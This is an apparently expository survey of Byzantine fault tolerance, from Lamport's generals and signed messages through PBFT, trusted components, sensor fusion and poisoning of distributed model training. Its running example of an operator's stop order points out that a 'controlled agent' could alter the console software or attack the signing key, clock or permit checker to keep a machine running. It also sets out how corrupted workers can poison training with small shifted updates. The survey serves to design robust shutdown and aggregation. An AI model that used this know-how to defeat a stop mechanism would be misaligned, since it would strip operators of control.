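Adding a fourth general makes the problem solvable. The 1982 algorithm for four generals and one traitor takes two rounds. The commander first sends his order to each of the three lieutenants. Each lieutenant then tells the other two what he received. Every lieutenant has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and he obeys the majority. If a message doesn't arrive, he treats it as "retreat".

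The table shows two runs. In the first, Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the commander orders an attack. In the second, the commander is the traitor and sends "attack" to Lieutenant 1, "retreat" to Lieutenant 2 and nothing to Lieutenant 3.

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Report from the commander | Reports from the other lieutenants | Order obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | 2: attack; 3: retreat | attack |
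| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | 1: attack; 3: retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | 2: retreat; 3: retreat | retreat |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | 1: attack; 3: retreat | retreat |
| Commander | 3 | none, treated as retreat | 1: attack; 2: retreat | retreat |

A traitorous lieutenant can tell the other two whatever he likes, but each of them also has two true reports, so both obey the commander. A traitorous commander can send the lieutenants different orders, but all the lieutenants are then loyal and pass on what they received. They end up with the same three reports, one "attack" and two "retreat", so they all follow the same majority. Lieutenant 1 retreats although the commander told him to attack, but this doesn't violate IC2, which requires obedience only when the commander is loyal.

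The lieutenants don't need to know who the traitor is. In the run where Lieutenant 3 lies, Lieutenant 1 hears two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat". He would hear the same if the commander were the traitor and had sent "retreat" to Lieutenant 3. Attacking is right in both cases because Lieutenant 2 attacks too. With only three generals, Lieutenant 1 had one report of each kind, so neither choice was safe.

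SIFT's designers used a similar exchange for their clocks. Four clocks first build identical lists of all four readings. Each clock then ignores any entry that isn't close to at least two others, and sets itself to the median of the rest. The median is a sound rule as long as every clock applies it to the same list.

Two traitors can defeat the four generals. If the commander and Lieutenant 3 are both traitors, the commander can send "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 3 then tells Lieutenant 1 that his own order was "attack" and tells Lieutenant 2 that it was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 now has a two-to-one majority for "attack", while Lieutenant 2 has one for "retreat".

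### Two or more traitors

With seven generals and two traitors, the lieutenants have to check one another's relays as well as the commander's order. The 1982 algorithm does this recursively. After hearing from the commander, each of the six lieutenants acts as commander in a smaller exchange, sending the value he received to the other five using the two-round procedure above. Each lieutenant ends up with six values, his own and the five that the others relayed, and obeys the majority, or retreats if there is none.

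If the original commander is a traitor, at most one of the six lieutenants is also a traitor. Six is more than three times one, so the two-round procedure works among them, and all the loyal lieutenants get the same version of every relay. They therefore hold the same six values and obey the same order.

If the original commander is loyal, both traitors may be among the six lieutenants. Six is not more than three times two, so the loyal lieutenants may disagree about what the traitors relayed, but this disagreement is harmless. When a loyal lieutenant relays the order to the other five, three of them are loyal, and their correct reports outvote any lies from the two traitors. Every loyal lieutenant therefore has the true order in at least four of his six places, which is a majority whatever the traitors put in the other two.

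The same nesting works for any *f*, as long as *n* > 3*f*, and it takes *f* + 1 rounds. The number of messages is (*n* − 1) in the opening round, (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) in the next, and so on, with one more factor each time. For the smallest group that can tolerate each number of traitors, the totals are:

| Traitors tolerated | Parties needed | Rounds | Messages for one order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
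| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

Generals can cut these totals by combining messages. The number of rounds is harder to reduce because, as Lamport and colleagues report, Fischer and Lynch had shown that any solution for *f* traitors may need messages to pass along a chain of *f* + 1 steps. Pease and colleagues had meant their algorithm only as proof that a solution existed, and Dolev (1982) and his co-authors soon published improvements on it. Lamport and colleagues still thought that reliability against arbitrary faults inherently took a lot of resources. They saw no way to reduce the resources needed except to assume that some kinds of failure would not happen, and SIFT's reliability target ruled out that sort of assumption.

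### What the messages have to be like

The algorithm relies on three assumptions about oral messages.

- **Delivery:** Every message that a general sends arrives unchanged.
- **Known sender:** The receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- **Detectable silence:** The receiver can tell when a message is missing.

Without the assumptions that messages are delivered correctly and that receivers know who sent them, a traitor could alter what one loyal lieutenant tells another, or send extra messages in a loyal lieutenant's name. Because the generals can also detect a missing message, a traitor can't block a decision by staying silent.

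Real hardware satisfies these assumptions only in part. Communication lines fail, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a broken line from a faulty processor at one end of it. Lamport and colleagues therefore count both towards *f*, so a system built for two faults can survive one bad processor and one bad line. They recommend fixed lines between processors so that each receiver can identify the sender. If messages pass through a switching network instead, a faulty switch can impersonate an honest processor, so the designer has to include the switches in the analysis.

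Detecting a missing message is the hardest of the three, because it relies on time-outs, which require clocks that roughly agree. According to the 1982 paper, keeping clocks in agreement when some processors are faulty is as difficult as the generals' problem. SIFT therefore had to synchronize its clocks before it could rely on time-outs for anything else. Later work covers cases where delays have no known limit, some parties cannot communicate directly, or messages carry signatures.

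### What *n* counts, and what agreement leaves open

The *n* in *n* > 3*f* counts the parties that must act alike and the party whose value they are trying to agree on. Seven parties can tolerate two traitors, while a single receiver with seven channels can tolerate three traitors among them.

A system with several inputs and several computers needs both counts. Suppose all its computers must use the same correct temperature reading, even if any two of its thermometers and computers are faulty. Five thermometers are enough because at least three are honest, so the median of the five readings lies within the range of the honest ones. Six computers are also enough, because each thermometer in turn acts as commander with the six computers as lieutenants, making seven parties with at most two faulty. After five such exchanges, every honest computer holds the same five readings and takes the same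 median.

The exchanges do not correct a false reading. If a thermometer sticks at 1,000 degrees and sends that value to all six computers, they will correctly agree that it reported 1,000. IC1 holds, and IC2 does not apply because the thermometer is faulty. Lamport and colleagues call for redundant input devices for this reason, and here taking the median of the five thermometers' readings keeps the stuck one from skewing the result.

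The 1982 algorithm also works when the value of a non-faulty device changes while the processors are reading it, provided that each lieutenant takes a median where the procedure calls for a majority. The honest processors then agree on a value within the range of those the device gave them.

Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that, in a majority vote, a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and that neither plan could then be called bad. This argument is fair for generals who differ over whether to attack, but it seems weaker when the reports concern a fact. Honest channels may be evenly divided because half have not yet received a stop order, and "run" is then the wrong answer.

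SIFT's guarantee covered only what happened between its sensors and its actuators, the devices that move the aircraft's control surfaces. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the design did not address faulty sensors, faulty actuators or incorrect flight-control programs. Each computer sent out its own copy of every command, and equipment outside SIFT had to combine the copies, for example by a vote at the actuators.

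## 1982 to 2026: How signatures, delays and network paths change the count

The rule *n* > 3*f* applies when generals can lie about what they heard, can all reach one another directly, and notice when a message is missing. Changing any of these conditions changes how many traitors a system can tolerate.

### Signed orders

Lamport and colleagues also considered generals who sign their messages. Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or secretly alter what he has signed, and anyone can check a signature. Traitors can use one another's signatures.

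The commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant. When a lieutenant receives an order he hasn't seen before, he keeps it, adds his signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not yet signed it. After *f* + 1 rounds, a lieutenant who has kept only one order obeys it. Otherwise he follows a rule fixed in advance, such as always retreating.

Two traitors among four generals can prevent agreement when messages are oral, but not when they are signed. Suppose the commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors, and the commander sends a signed "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and a signed "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. The two loyal lieutenants forward these orders to each other, so each has both orders and retreats. They also know that the commander is a traitor, because only he could have signed both orders.

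The traitors might try to reveal the second order too late for anyone to pass it on. The commander could send "attack" to both loyal lieutenants and give a signed "retreat" only to Lieutenant 3, who shows it to Lieutenant 1 at the last moment. To prevent this, the algorithm requires one more signature in each round than in the round before. An order that arrives in the third and last round must carry three signatures, and the traitors can supply only two. If Lieutenant 3 shows the order a round earlier, Lieutenant 1 still has time to pass it on.

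The same reasoning works for any number of traitors. An order that arrives in the last round carries the signatures of *f* lieutenants. If the commander is a traitor, at most *f* − 1 lieutenants are, so at least one signer is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone else. If the commander is loyal, there is only one order, because nobody can forge another.

Signatures also help a stop machine with a single receiver. Suppose the operator's console signs each order and the seven channels only carry it. A corrupted channel can withhold the order but can't turn "stop" into "run", so one honest channel is enough and the requirement falls from *n* > 2*f* to *n* > *f*. The orders need serial numbers, or a corrupted channel could replay an old "run" with a valid signature.

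### What a signature cannot prove

In the original example, three of the seven channels are monitoring programs that report what they observe at the console. A signature proves which program sent a report, but a corrupted program can still sign a false report.

The same limit applies when several parties must agree on a fact that each has observed for itself. Suppose seven computers have each checked whether the operator pressed "stop". If each in turn acts as commander and sends a signed report of what it saw, all the honest computers end up with the same seven reports, however many of the others are corrupted. But if four are corrupted and report "run", a majority vote will give "run" even if all three honest computers saw the operator press "stop". As with the stop channels, no other rule can guarantee the right answer when half the computers may be corrupted. Signatures therefore let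 the parties agree on one commander's order despite any number of traitors, but the parties still need *n* > 2*f* to find the right answer from their own observations.

### Accidents and malicious intelligence

Lamport and colleagues distinguish two threats to signatures. The first is random malfunction, for which they suggest a simple scheme. Each processor has a secret odd number *K* and signs a message *M* by multiplying *M* by *K* and keeping the remainder after division by *P*, a power of two. If *P* is 256 and *K* is 77, the signature on message 3 is 231. A receiver checks it by multiplying 231 by 133, which reverses the effect of 77, and keeping the remainder after division by 256, which is 3. A broken processor that sends random numbers has one chance in 256 of producing the right signature, and the designer can make this as unlikely as they wish by choosing a larger *P*.

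The second threat is what Lamport and colleagues call "malicious intelligence", such as a person using a working processor to disrupt the system. This simple scheme offers no protection against such an attacker, because anyone who knows the checking number 133, or sees that 231 is the signature on 3, can work out that the secret number is 77. They therefore treat making signatures secure against an intelligent attacker as a problem for cryptography.

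A signature is reliable only while the adversary can't obtain the key or control whatever does the signing. Suppose there are three generals, a loyal commander and two lieutenants, and Lieutenant 2 is a traitor who has stolen the commander's key. The commander orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 shows Lieutenant 1 a "retreat" order with the commander's signature. Lieutenant 1 holds two conflicting signed orders, so he retreats and disobeys a loyal commander, which is the failure that signatures were meant to prevent. A controlled agent might not need to steal the key if the operator's console signs whatever order its software supplies and the agent can change that software.

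### Paths that share a relay

So far, all the generals could reach one another directly. In most networks, messages pass through relays, and a corrupted relay can change every oral message it carries. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that *n* parties can then reach agreement exactly when *n* > 3*f* and the network's connectivity, the smallest number of parties whose removal would split the network, is at least 2*f* + 1. The connectivity condition is equivalent to having at least 2*f* + 1 paths between every two parties, with no relay in common.

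Four parties, A, B, C and D, connected in a ring in that order, satisfy the first condition for one traitor but not the second. A and C can communicate only through B and D, so removing both would separate them. If A sends "stop" and D is corrupted, C can receive "stop" from B and "run" from D. C can't tell which is right, even if it knows that either B or D is corrupted. Dolev describes the corrupted party as a filter that can always give A and C different values.

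With 2*f* + 1 separate paths, the receiver accepts any value that arrives over *f* + 1 of them. A corrupted relay might invent many copies that seem to have come by different routes. In Dolev's remedy, each relay records which neighbour gave it the message. A corrupted relay can leave out its own name, but the next honest relay adds it. Every false copy therefore carries the name of at least one corrupted relay, so at most *f* false copies can have no relay in common. The receiver looks for *f* + 1 matching copies with no relay in common, which it can do without a map of the network, and finds the right value even if most of the copies it receives are false.

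In the stop example, suppose the three monitoring programs send their reports through the same network switch. An adversary who controls the switch and one other channel then controls four of the seven votes. The machine would do better to count the majority of those three reports as a single vote. It would then have five votes, and an adversary who controlled two devices could falsify at most two of them.

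Signatures relax this requirement too. Lamport and colleagues show that their signed algorithm works whenever the loyal generals can reach one another through loyal generals. In the ring of four, A and C need only one honest neighbour between them, because the corrupted one can block a signed order but can't change it.

### Delays without a limit

The signed algorithm depends on deadlines. A message with *k* signatures must arrive within *k* times the longest possible delay, plus an allowance for differences between clocks. An asynchronous system has no known limit on delay, so no such deadline is safe.

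In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if message delays have no upper limit and even one process may stop without warning, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that any process will ever decide on a value. Each process in their model starts with a 0 or a 1. All those that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes. The result holds even though no process sends false messages and the network eventually delivers every message, exactly once and unaltered.

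In the proof, a situation is bivalent if either outcome is still possible. The first step is to show that some starting situation is bivalent. Suppose instead that the inputs always determined the outcome. If we change a set of inputs that leads to 0 into a set that leads to 1, one process's input at a time, some single change must flip the outcome. But the process whose input changed might stop before it sends anything. The others would then behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption.

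The second part of the proof shows that a bivalent situation can stay bivalent indefinitely. If delivering some waiting message to process P always settled the outcome, there would be two situations, one step apart, where delivering it led to 0 in one and 1 in the other. If that step belongs to another process, taking it before or after the delivery makes no difference, so a situation already settled on 0 could lead to 1. If the step belongs to P, then P might stop at that point, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether P had taken it. Both cases are impossible, so any waiting message can be delivered in some order of events that leaves the outcome open.

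This argument constructs an endless run in which no process stops and every message arrives, so an adversary who controls only the order of delivery can prevent a decision. Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic assumptions about timing, or for weaker guarantees, such as a decision with probability 1. They did not conclude that agreement is hopeless in practice.

### One receiver with a deadline

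This impossibility result concerns several parties that must agree. A single receiver can still learn a reliable sender's order over slow channels. Dolev notes that the copies need only arrive eventually, since the receiver can wait until *f* + 1 of them match. This still requires *n* > 2*f*, so seven channels tolerate three corrupted ones.

But a machine that waits for a stop order is usually still running. Suppose it must decide by a deadline. The *f* corrupted channels may never report, so the machine can't insist on more than *n* − *f* reports. The missing reports might, however, come from honest channels that are slow, and then all *f* corrupted channels are among those that did report. Only *n* − 2*f* of the reports are true, and they outnumber the false ones when *n* − 2*f* > *f*, that is, when

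*n* > 3*f*.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) applies the same argument to computers that must proceed without waiting for every reply. Seven channels then tolerate two corrupted ones instead of three. If two are corrupted, the machine decides from five reports, at least three of which are true. Three corrupted channels would leave it with four reports, and three of those could be false. The count is the same as for *f* Byzantine channels and *f* crashed ones, because a report that misses the deadline is as useless as one that never arrives.

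This assumes that at most *f* honest channels are late. If the machine runs by default when no messages arrive, an adversary who can delay all the honest channels can keep it running without forging anything.

### Reading silence as "stop"

The machine could instead run only while it receives new "run" reports from at least *r* of its *n* channels every second. After a stop order, only the *f* corrupted channels can still send "run", so the machine stops if *r* > *f*. Delaying messages no longer helps an adversary who wants to keep it running, because a missing report counts towards stopping.

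The cost is that the machine may halt when it shouldn't. While the operator wants it to run, it can do without *n* − *r* of the reports. With seven channels, the choice of *r* has these effects:

| "Run" reports needed each second | Corrupted channels that cannot keep the machine running | Missing or false reports that cannot halt it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

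If the machine needs all seven reports to run, any one channel, honest or broken, can stop it. A designer who fears a runaway machine more than an idle one would require more than four reports.

Each report must also show when it was made. Otherwise, an adversary could hold back honest "run" reports from before the stop order and release them afterwards.

Signatures can also let an operator stop a machine when all seven channels are corrupted. Suppose the operator's console signs permits that each expire after one second, and the machine runs only while it holds a valid one. One working channel is enough to deliver a permit. Because the channels can't create permits, the machine stops once the operator stops issuing them and the last one expires. This guarantee depends on the signing key, the machine's clock and the part of the machine that checks permits, so a controlled agent would have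 reason to attack those instead of the channels.

### Why PBFT uses 3*f* + 1 replicas

Castro and Liskov dealt with a harder case, in which several computers must act alike and the network may be slow. Their algorithm, PBFT, runs a service on *n* replicas, which are computers that each hold a copy of the service's data. The replicas must carry out all requests in the same order, or their copies will diverge.

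One replica, the primary, gives each request a number and sends it to the others. The replicas then send one another messages identifying the request they received under that number. When 2*f* + 1 of the 3*f* + 1 replicas, including the primary, support the same request, no other request can get the same number from that primary. A further round of messages preserves the decision if the replicas replace the primary. The replicas then carry out the request, and the client accepts a result once *f* + 1 of them have sent it.

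A quorum is a group large enough to settle a decision. With seven replicas and *f* equal to two, a quorum has five members, so any two quorums share at least three replicas. At least one of those three is honest, and an honest replica won't support two different requests under the same number.

PBFT uses signatures, but it still needs at least 3*f* + 1 replicas when messages can be delayed without limit. Suppose there are only six replicas, A to F, and the adversary controls E and F. It delays all messages between A and B on one side and C and D on the other. A and B must be able to continue with only E and F, because C and D might have failed. For the same reason, C and D must be able to continue without A and B. E and F can then sign one request for A and B and a different one for C and D. Both sets of signatures are valid, and the honest replicas can't see the contradiction until they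 have acted on different requests. In the signed algorithm of 1982, the loyal generals avoid this by waiting long enough to compare orders.

PBFT keeps its replicas consistent without relying on timing, but to answer requests it needs delays not to grow indefinitely, as one would expect from the 1985 result. Castro and Liskov thought that depending on timing for correctness was dangerous, because an attacker could delay honest replicas until the others wrongly classed them as faulty and excluded them. They point out that this is generally easier than taking control of an honest replica. A file system they built with PBFT was only 3% slower than a standard one without replicas.

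*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* also assumes that replicas fail independently. To make this plausible under attack, it recommends a different operating system, implementation, administrator and main password for each replica. The method cannot mask a software error present in all the replicas, according to the paper's conclusion as quoted in a 2015 summary of the same title.

### Trusted components

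PBFT needs *f* more replicas than a system that only has to survive crashes, mainly because a corrupted replica can send different messages to different receivers, which is called equivocation. If a small trusted part inside each replica prevents equivocation, 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough. Quorums then have *f* + 1 members, and any two share at least one replica. That replica may be corrupted, but it can't support two conflicting requests.

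*Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of trusted component. One keeps a log, as in A2M (attested append-only memory). The replica can add entries but can't change existing ones, and the component signs a statement of what each position contains, so a primary can't put two requests in the same position. The other keeps a counter, as in the MinBFT protocol. It attaches the next number to each message and signs the pair.

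Bessani, Correia and colleagues show in *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) how the counter stops a corrupted primary from getting two honest replicas to accept different statements. Suppose the primary makes two contradictory statements, which its component numbers 47 and 55. The other replicas accept only an unbroken sequence. Those that don't receive 47 stop at 46, those that receive 47 but not 55 stop at 54, and those that receive both see the contradiction.

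The two papers disagree about the drawbacks of using fewer replicas. Gupta and colleagues raise three objections. First, a request can go through with *f* + 1 replicas, of which *f* may be corrupted, so perhaps only one honest replica carries it out promptly, and a client waiting for *f* + 1 matching results may wait indefinitely. Second, they argue that these protocols are slow because they process requests one after another. Third, an attacker may be able to mount a rollback attack by restarting the trusted component from an old saved state, so that its counter repeats numbers. They say that common hardware such as Intel's SGX is open to these attacks, and that counters secure against them take tens of milliseconds per use.

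Some protocols use 3*f* + 1 replicas instead of 2*f* + 1 and need a trusted component only once per request, at the primary. In tests with 97 replicas, they handled up to 185% more requests than the protocols with 2*f* + 1. The tests used SGX hardware that was itself vulnerable to rollback.

Bessani and colleagues accept that clients can be left waiting, but note that some protocols with 3*f* + 1 replicas have the same problem. To solve it, they have replicas forward their decisions to one another, which they calculate adds 2% more messages when *f* is 10 and the replicas handle 500 requests at a time. They reject the complaint about speed because a replica can use several counters in parallel. *Not eXactly Byzantine* (2025) likewise reports a highly parallel design with trusted components, so speed seems to depend on engineering.

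Rollback is the more serious issue when the adversary is intelligent. Bessani and colleagues respond that a component can keep its key and counter only in working memory, so restarting it erases both. The attacker can then stop the replica but can't make the component reuse a counter value. This addresses rollback, but the component must still resist every other way of extracting its key or changing its program.

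One broken trusted component can be enough to defeat the system. Seven replicas with quorums of four should tolerate three corrupted replicas. But if only the primary is corrupted and its component signs two messages with the same number, the primary can send one request to three honest replicas and a different request to the other three. If the adversary also delays messages between the two groups, each group forms a quorum with the primary, and they carry out different requests. PBFT with seven replicas would survive two corrupted ones without relying on trusted components.

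Some newer systems let designers choose how much to trust. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (2025) criticises earlier systems for fixing the division between trusted and untrusted parts in advance, and lets designers fit it to the threats they expect. *Fides* (2025) falls back to 3*f* + 1 replicas and quorums of 2*f* + 1 if attackers compromise the trusted hardware throughout the system, which presumably helps only if someone notices the compromise in time. *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026) combines replicas that have trusted components with replicas that don't. It still assumes that an attacker who controls a replica's operating system can't extract the component's keys, forge its signatures or make it run different code. If all the components are the same model, a single flaw could break that assumption for all of them.

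## 1986 to 2026: What a corrupted minority can still do to the result

While the corrupted channels stay below the threshold, an adversary can't push the median beyond the honest readings, but it can shift it within their range. Suppose a very large number of sensors have normally distributed errors, and an adversary replaces the lowest 10% of the readings with very high ones. The median moves to the original 60th percentile, a quarter of a standard deviation too high. Replacing 20% moves it by about half a standard deviation, and replacing 40% by about 1.3.

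Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) point out in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* that some error usually remains even with unlimited data, so adding sensors doesn't usually remove it if the adversary's share stays the same. For the mean, they relate the size of this error to how much the honest data vary. Suppose that discarding any fraction ε of an honest population moves its mean by at most ρ. If two such populations differ only in a fraction ε of their data, discarding the differing data from each leaves the same remainder. Each mean is within ρ of the remainder's mean, so the two means are at most 2ρ apart. An adversary who can falsify a fraction ε of the data can make one population look like the other, but their means differ little if honest readings lie close together.

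### Agreeing to within a small margin

The 1982 proof showed that groups of 3*f* or fewer can't guarantee even approximate agreement. For larger groups, *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) gave a procedure that guarantees the honest parties end up within any chosen margin of one another, with final values inside the range of the values they started with.

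In each round, every party sends its current value to all the others. Each party then discards the *f* lowest and *f* highest values it received. Its new value is the average of the lowest remaining value and every *f*th value after it, which includes all the remaining values when *f* is 1.

Suppose computers A, B and C hold 98, 100 and 104, and a fourth computer, D, is corrupted. D sends 0 to A and 1,000 to the other two. A discards 0 and 104, averages 98 and 100, and gets 99. B and C discard 98 and 1,000, average 100 and 104, and get 102. The spread of the honest values falls from 6 to 3. If D does the same in the next two rounds, the spread falls to 1.5 and then to 0.75.

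D can largely choose what the others agree on, though it can't prevent agreement. If it sends everyone the same number *x*, between 98 and 104, all three honest computers discard 98 and 104 and move to (100 + *x*)/2. D can therefore pick any result from 99 to 102.

Averaging only every *f*th remaining value speeds up agreement when there are several faults. Suppose there are seven computers, two of them corrupted, and the honest values are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The corrupted computers send 0 to one honest computer and 1 to another. After discarding two values at each end, the first computer has 0, 0 and 1, and the second has 1, 1 and 1. Averaging all three values would give 1/3 and 1. Averaging only the first and third values gives 1/2 and 1, which are closer together.

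With this rule, the spread of the honest values at least halves in every round if *n* > 3*f*, and it shrinks faster in larger groups. With ten computers and one fault, it falls to an eighth or less. Dolev and colleagues proved that no other averaging rule that always stays within the range of the honest values can guarantee a faster reduction in a single round.

A false value can also add unnecessary rounds. Each party uses the spread of all the values it receives in the first round, including false ones, to decide how many rounds to run. In the example with A, B and C, three rounds are enough to bring the honest values within 1 unit of each other, but a false first value of 1,000,000 would make the computers plan for 20. To limit this, a party can stop early once *f* + 1 others have announced that they are stopping, since at least one of those must be honest.

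When there is no limit on how long messages can take, a party can wait for only *n* − *f* values. Two honest parties' lists may then differ in 2*f* places instead of *f*, so the procedure averages every 2*f*th value and needs *n* > 5*f*. The parties can still bring their values as close together as they like, although the 1985 result rules out any guarantee of exact agreement.

The count also depends on whether a corrupted party can tell different receivers different things. An asymmetric fault may show each receiver a different value, while a symmetric fault shows them all the same false one. A benign fault, such as a missing reply, is obvious to everyone. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, who extend these procedures to faults that move between parties, cite an earlier result that *a* asymmetric, *s* symmetric and *b* benign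 faults require

*n* > 3*a* + 2*s* + *b*.

Seven parties can therefore tolerate two asymmetric faults, three symmetric ones or six benign ones. Preventing asymmetric faults, for example with a shared broadcast line, lets a group tolerate more corrupted members, but those members can still influence the result. In the example, D chose the final value by sending everyone the same number.

### Sensors that report a range

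A thermometer accurate to within 2 degrees that reads 100 gives a range from 98 to 102. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, combines such ranges from *n* sensors, of which at most *f* are corrupted. The true value lies in every honest range, so it lies in at least *n* − *f* of the *n* ranges. Marzullo's aggregator finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least *n* − *f* ranges and returns everything between them.

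Suppose the true temperature is 101 and three honest thermometers report [98, 102], [99, 103] and [100, 104]. These ranges overlap in [100, 102]. A fourth, corrupted thermometer reports [101.5, 105.5]. With *f* equal to 1, the aggregator looks for points that lie in at least three of the four ranges. The lowest is 100, and the highest is 103, because [99, 103], [100, 104] and the false range all contain it. The result, [100, 103], still contains the true temperature, but its midpoint has moved from 101 to 101.5.

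A report further from the true temperature would have had less effect on the result. If the corrupted thermometer reports [110, 114], the result is [100, 102], and Marzullo's method identifies that thermometer as faulty because its range does not touch the result. The report of [101.5, 105.5] passes this test. The corrupted thermometer widens the result most by reporting [99, 103], which makes the result [99, 103]. Since that range contains the true temperature, no test could show that the report is false.

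The result can also jump when a report changes only slightly. If the false range starts at 103, the top of the result is 103, but moving that start to 103.01 drops the top to 102. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that Marzullo's result always contains the true value. But Rushby generally prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result.

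The width of the result depends on how many sensors may be false. If *n* > 3*f*, the result is no wider than one of the honest ranges. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee show in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that if only *n* > 2*f* holds, the result is no wider than the two widest honest ranges added together. This bound holds because each end of the result lies in at least one honest range, and any two honest ranges overlap at the true value.

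Ivanov and colleagues also studied what an attacker can do within that limit. In their system the sensors take turns transmitting on a shared line, so each can receive the reports sent before its own. The attacker wants to make the result as wide as possible, so that the system registers a possible danger, but each false range must touch the result to escape detection. An attacker who controls the last sensor to transmit can see every honest range before choosing that sensor's range.

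Ivanov and colleagues found that corrupting the least precise sensors doesn't make the worst case worse, because those sensors' honest ranges are already wide. The worst case for a given number of corrupted sensors can always arise from corrupting the most precise ones, so those deserve protection first. They also recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first, when they have the fewest ranges from other sensors to copy. In one calculation, two of five sensors were corrupted and the ranges had widths of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20. The average width of the result was 6.7 when the most precise sensors transmitted first and 10.3 when they transmitted last. That average assumes all the sensors are equally likely to be corrupted, but a deliberate attacker would choose which ones to corrupt.

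More recent systems try to learn which sources deserve trust. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) estimates trust in several agents that report the objects they detect. In one test, two agents were attacked after two seconds and began reporting objects that weren't there. Tracking errors rose sharply under ordinary fusion, but accounting for the estimated trust in each agent improved the combined result. According to the paper, attackers who coordinate can still support one another's false detections, which are hard to dismiss unless strongly trusted agents contradict them.

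*CRSF* (2026) considers a corrupted server that works with corrupted sensors. In the earlier protocol it builds on, a single server decides which sensors' submissions count, so a corrupted server can defeat a majority rule without any more corrupted sensors. If two of seven sensors are corrupted, the server can leave out four honest ones, which gives the corrupted pair a majority of the remaining three.

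### Estimating the state of a moving system

Control systems often estimate a state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, from sensors that measure different things. A system is observable if its sensors' readings over time, together with its known laws of motion, are enough to determine the state. According to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), when the readings contain no noise, the state can be recovered exactly despite *s* attacked sensors if and only if the system remains observable after losing any 2*s* sensors.

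The 2*s* arises in the same way as the 2*f* in *n* > 2*f*. If the system is no longer observable after losing some set of 2*s* sensors, then two different states produce identical readings on all the other sensors. An adversary can make the two states look the same by falsifying one half of the 2*s* sensors in the first state and the other half in the second, as with the six stop channels.

If every sensor could determine the state by itself, one sensor left after the loss of any 2*s* would be enough, and the condition would be just *n* > 2*s*. Usually some sensors can't. For example, suppose a cart moving along a track at a constant speed has three position sensors and four speed sensors. A position sensor also reveals the speed, because the position changes over time, but a speed sensor never reveals where the cart started. At least one position sensor must therefore be left after the loss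 of any 2*s* sensors. That allows only one attacked sensor, whereas seven sensors that could each determine the state would tolerate three. If the adversary can attack two, it can make two position sensors report a place 10 metres ahead of the true one. The speed readings fit either place, so the aggregator can't determine whether those two sensors are false or the third one is.

*On Redundant Observability* (2018) shows that the condition is equivalent to one for error-correcting codes. A code that can correct *s* wrong symbols must also be able to recover the message after losing any 2*s* symbols. According to *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019), a system can also tolerate *r* attacked actuators only if its state can be determined after removing any 2*s* sensors and without knowing what any 2*r* of the actuators are doing.

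Checking the condition can take a lot of work. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that a designer has to test every set of remaining sensors. With 20 sensors and five attacked, there are 184,756 such sets.

Exact recovery also requires noise-free readings. With noisy sensors, an attacker can add an error small enough to pass for noise, and the aggregator can't fully remove it.

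### Training a model with corrupted workers

A plain average is as fragile when many computers train one machine-learning model as it is with thermometers. In each round, a server sends the model's parameters to all the workers. Each worker computes an update from its own share of the data and sends it back. The server combines the updates and starts the next round. Researchers have proposed more robust ways to combine them. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, while Krum compares whole updates. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses the single update with the lowest total.

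In a model with a million parameters, a large change to one of them may add little to the total distance, so Krum can miss it. Another rule, Bulyan, therefore runs Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then takes a trimmed mean of that group. It is designed for at most (*n* − 3)/4 corrupted workers, a little less than a quarter.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a harmful update need not stand out, contrary to the assumption behind all these rules. In the paper's attack, the corrupted workers estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter from their own honest calculations. They all report μ + *z*σ, where *z* is small enough that some honest workers are further from the mean.

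Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupted and all report μ + *z*σ. If two of the 26 honest workers report more than that and the other 24 report less, the false value is the median. Baruch and colleagues choose *z* so that about 4% of workers exceed μ + *z*σ, which gives *z* = 1.75. But only 26 workers are honest, and two of 26 is nearly 8%, so 1.4 would be a safer choice for the attacker. They used values of up to 1.5 in their experiments.

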